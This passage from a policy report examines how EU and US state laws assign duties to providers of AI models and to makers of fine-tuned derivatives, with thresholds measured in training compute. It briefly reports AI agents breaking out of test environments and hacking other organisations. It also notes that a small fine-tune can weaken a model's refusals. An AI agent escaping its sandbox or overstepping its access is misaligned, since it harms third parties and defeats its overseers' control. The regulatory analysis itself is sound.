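The duties of model providers, by contrast, are already enforceable. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order their withdrawal, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office also opened a complaint tool and a channel for companies that build on a model to report problems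 with it. That channel could help makers of daughter models who can't get documentation from the parent model's provider.

The best-known cases involve two developers' own models, so they don't test what someone who modifies another company's model has to do. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only requested information and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

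### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws on frontier models, which they define as foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one template.

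| Law | How it counts fine-tuning | Developers covered | Notable duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | adds it to the original training run | those who have used, or intend to use, that much computing themselves | large developers publish a safety framework |
| RAISE Act (New York) | closely similar definition | those who train a frontier model, but not those who only use, host or build applications on others' models | transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model |
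| SB 315 (Illinois) | adds it to the original training run | those who train a frontier model with that much computing | independent audits of large developers |

Llama-3.1-8B and nearly all its daughters are about 140 times below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that a handful of models exceed that threshold today, with projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

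The way these laws count fine-tuning will matter more if developers publish the weights of such models. Suppose training a parent took 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations and another company fine-tunes it with 10²⁴ more. The total is 1.51 × 10²⁶, so the daughter is a frontier model. But California's definition of a frontier developer, in CounselStack's copy of the statute, covers only a person who has used or intends to use more than 10²⁶ operations to train the model. The second company used only a hundredth of that, so it is probably not covered.

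Illinois's wording is less explicit about whose computing counts. One amendment to the bill would have clarified that the original developer is not responsible for an unaffiliated company's derivative, and that the unaffiliated company is covered only if it meets the definition itself. The engrossed text, which incorporates the changes one chamber adopted, omits this language.

Legislators in two of these states had considered rules that would have covered more daughter models. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have covered fine-tunes of very large models if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. New York's original act covered models distilled from frontier models if their computing costs exceeded $5 million, JD Supra reports. Since the March 2026 amendment, the act's definition has depended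 only on the amount of computing, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A federal bill from July 2026, *The Frontier Act*, counts fine-tuning in nearly the same way as California.

### The case for exempting small changes

There are good reasons to exempt most daughter models. A student who fine-tunes Llama over a weekend can't be expected to write a copyright policy, and regulators could hardly check the roughly 170,000 derivatives of Qwen. The parent's provider also knows far more about the pretraining data and usually has more money and staff for testing. Computing power is a reasonable first filter for the risk that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, because most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining.

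It is a much worse filter for changes in behaviour. In the controlled experiments, a hundred harmless examples could weaken a model's refusals. Training an 8-billion-weight model once on a hundred examples of 500 tokens each takes 2.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, a hundred-millionth of the EU threshold. The company that did this would know what data it had used, but it would generally not have to tell the Commission or its customers. Meta, which might remain responsible on Orrick's reading, would not know that the daughter model existed.

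The Commission accepts a version of this argument for large modifications. It reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such modifications will change a model's systemic risk, so the modifier should assess it. The experiments suggest that the effects of small modifications can be hard to foresee too, but these experiments mostly measured refusals and misaligned answers rather than the large-scale harms that the Act means by systemic risk.

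Limiting a modifier's duties to the modification also weakens the objection about cost. For a typical fine-tune, the modifier would mostly need to write an honest page that names the parent, the data and any tests. Many of the thin model cards on Hugging Face omit this information. Legislators could spare hobbyists by requiring the page only from companies with many users or high revenue. The American laws already reserve some duties for developers with high revenue, but only those that train frontier models. In SB 53, the California Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks that require further legislation. A customer-service daughter that gives a million people bad advice would probably not count as a catastrophic risk either.
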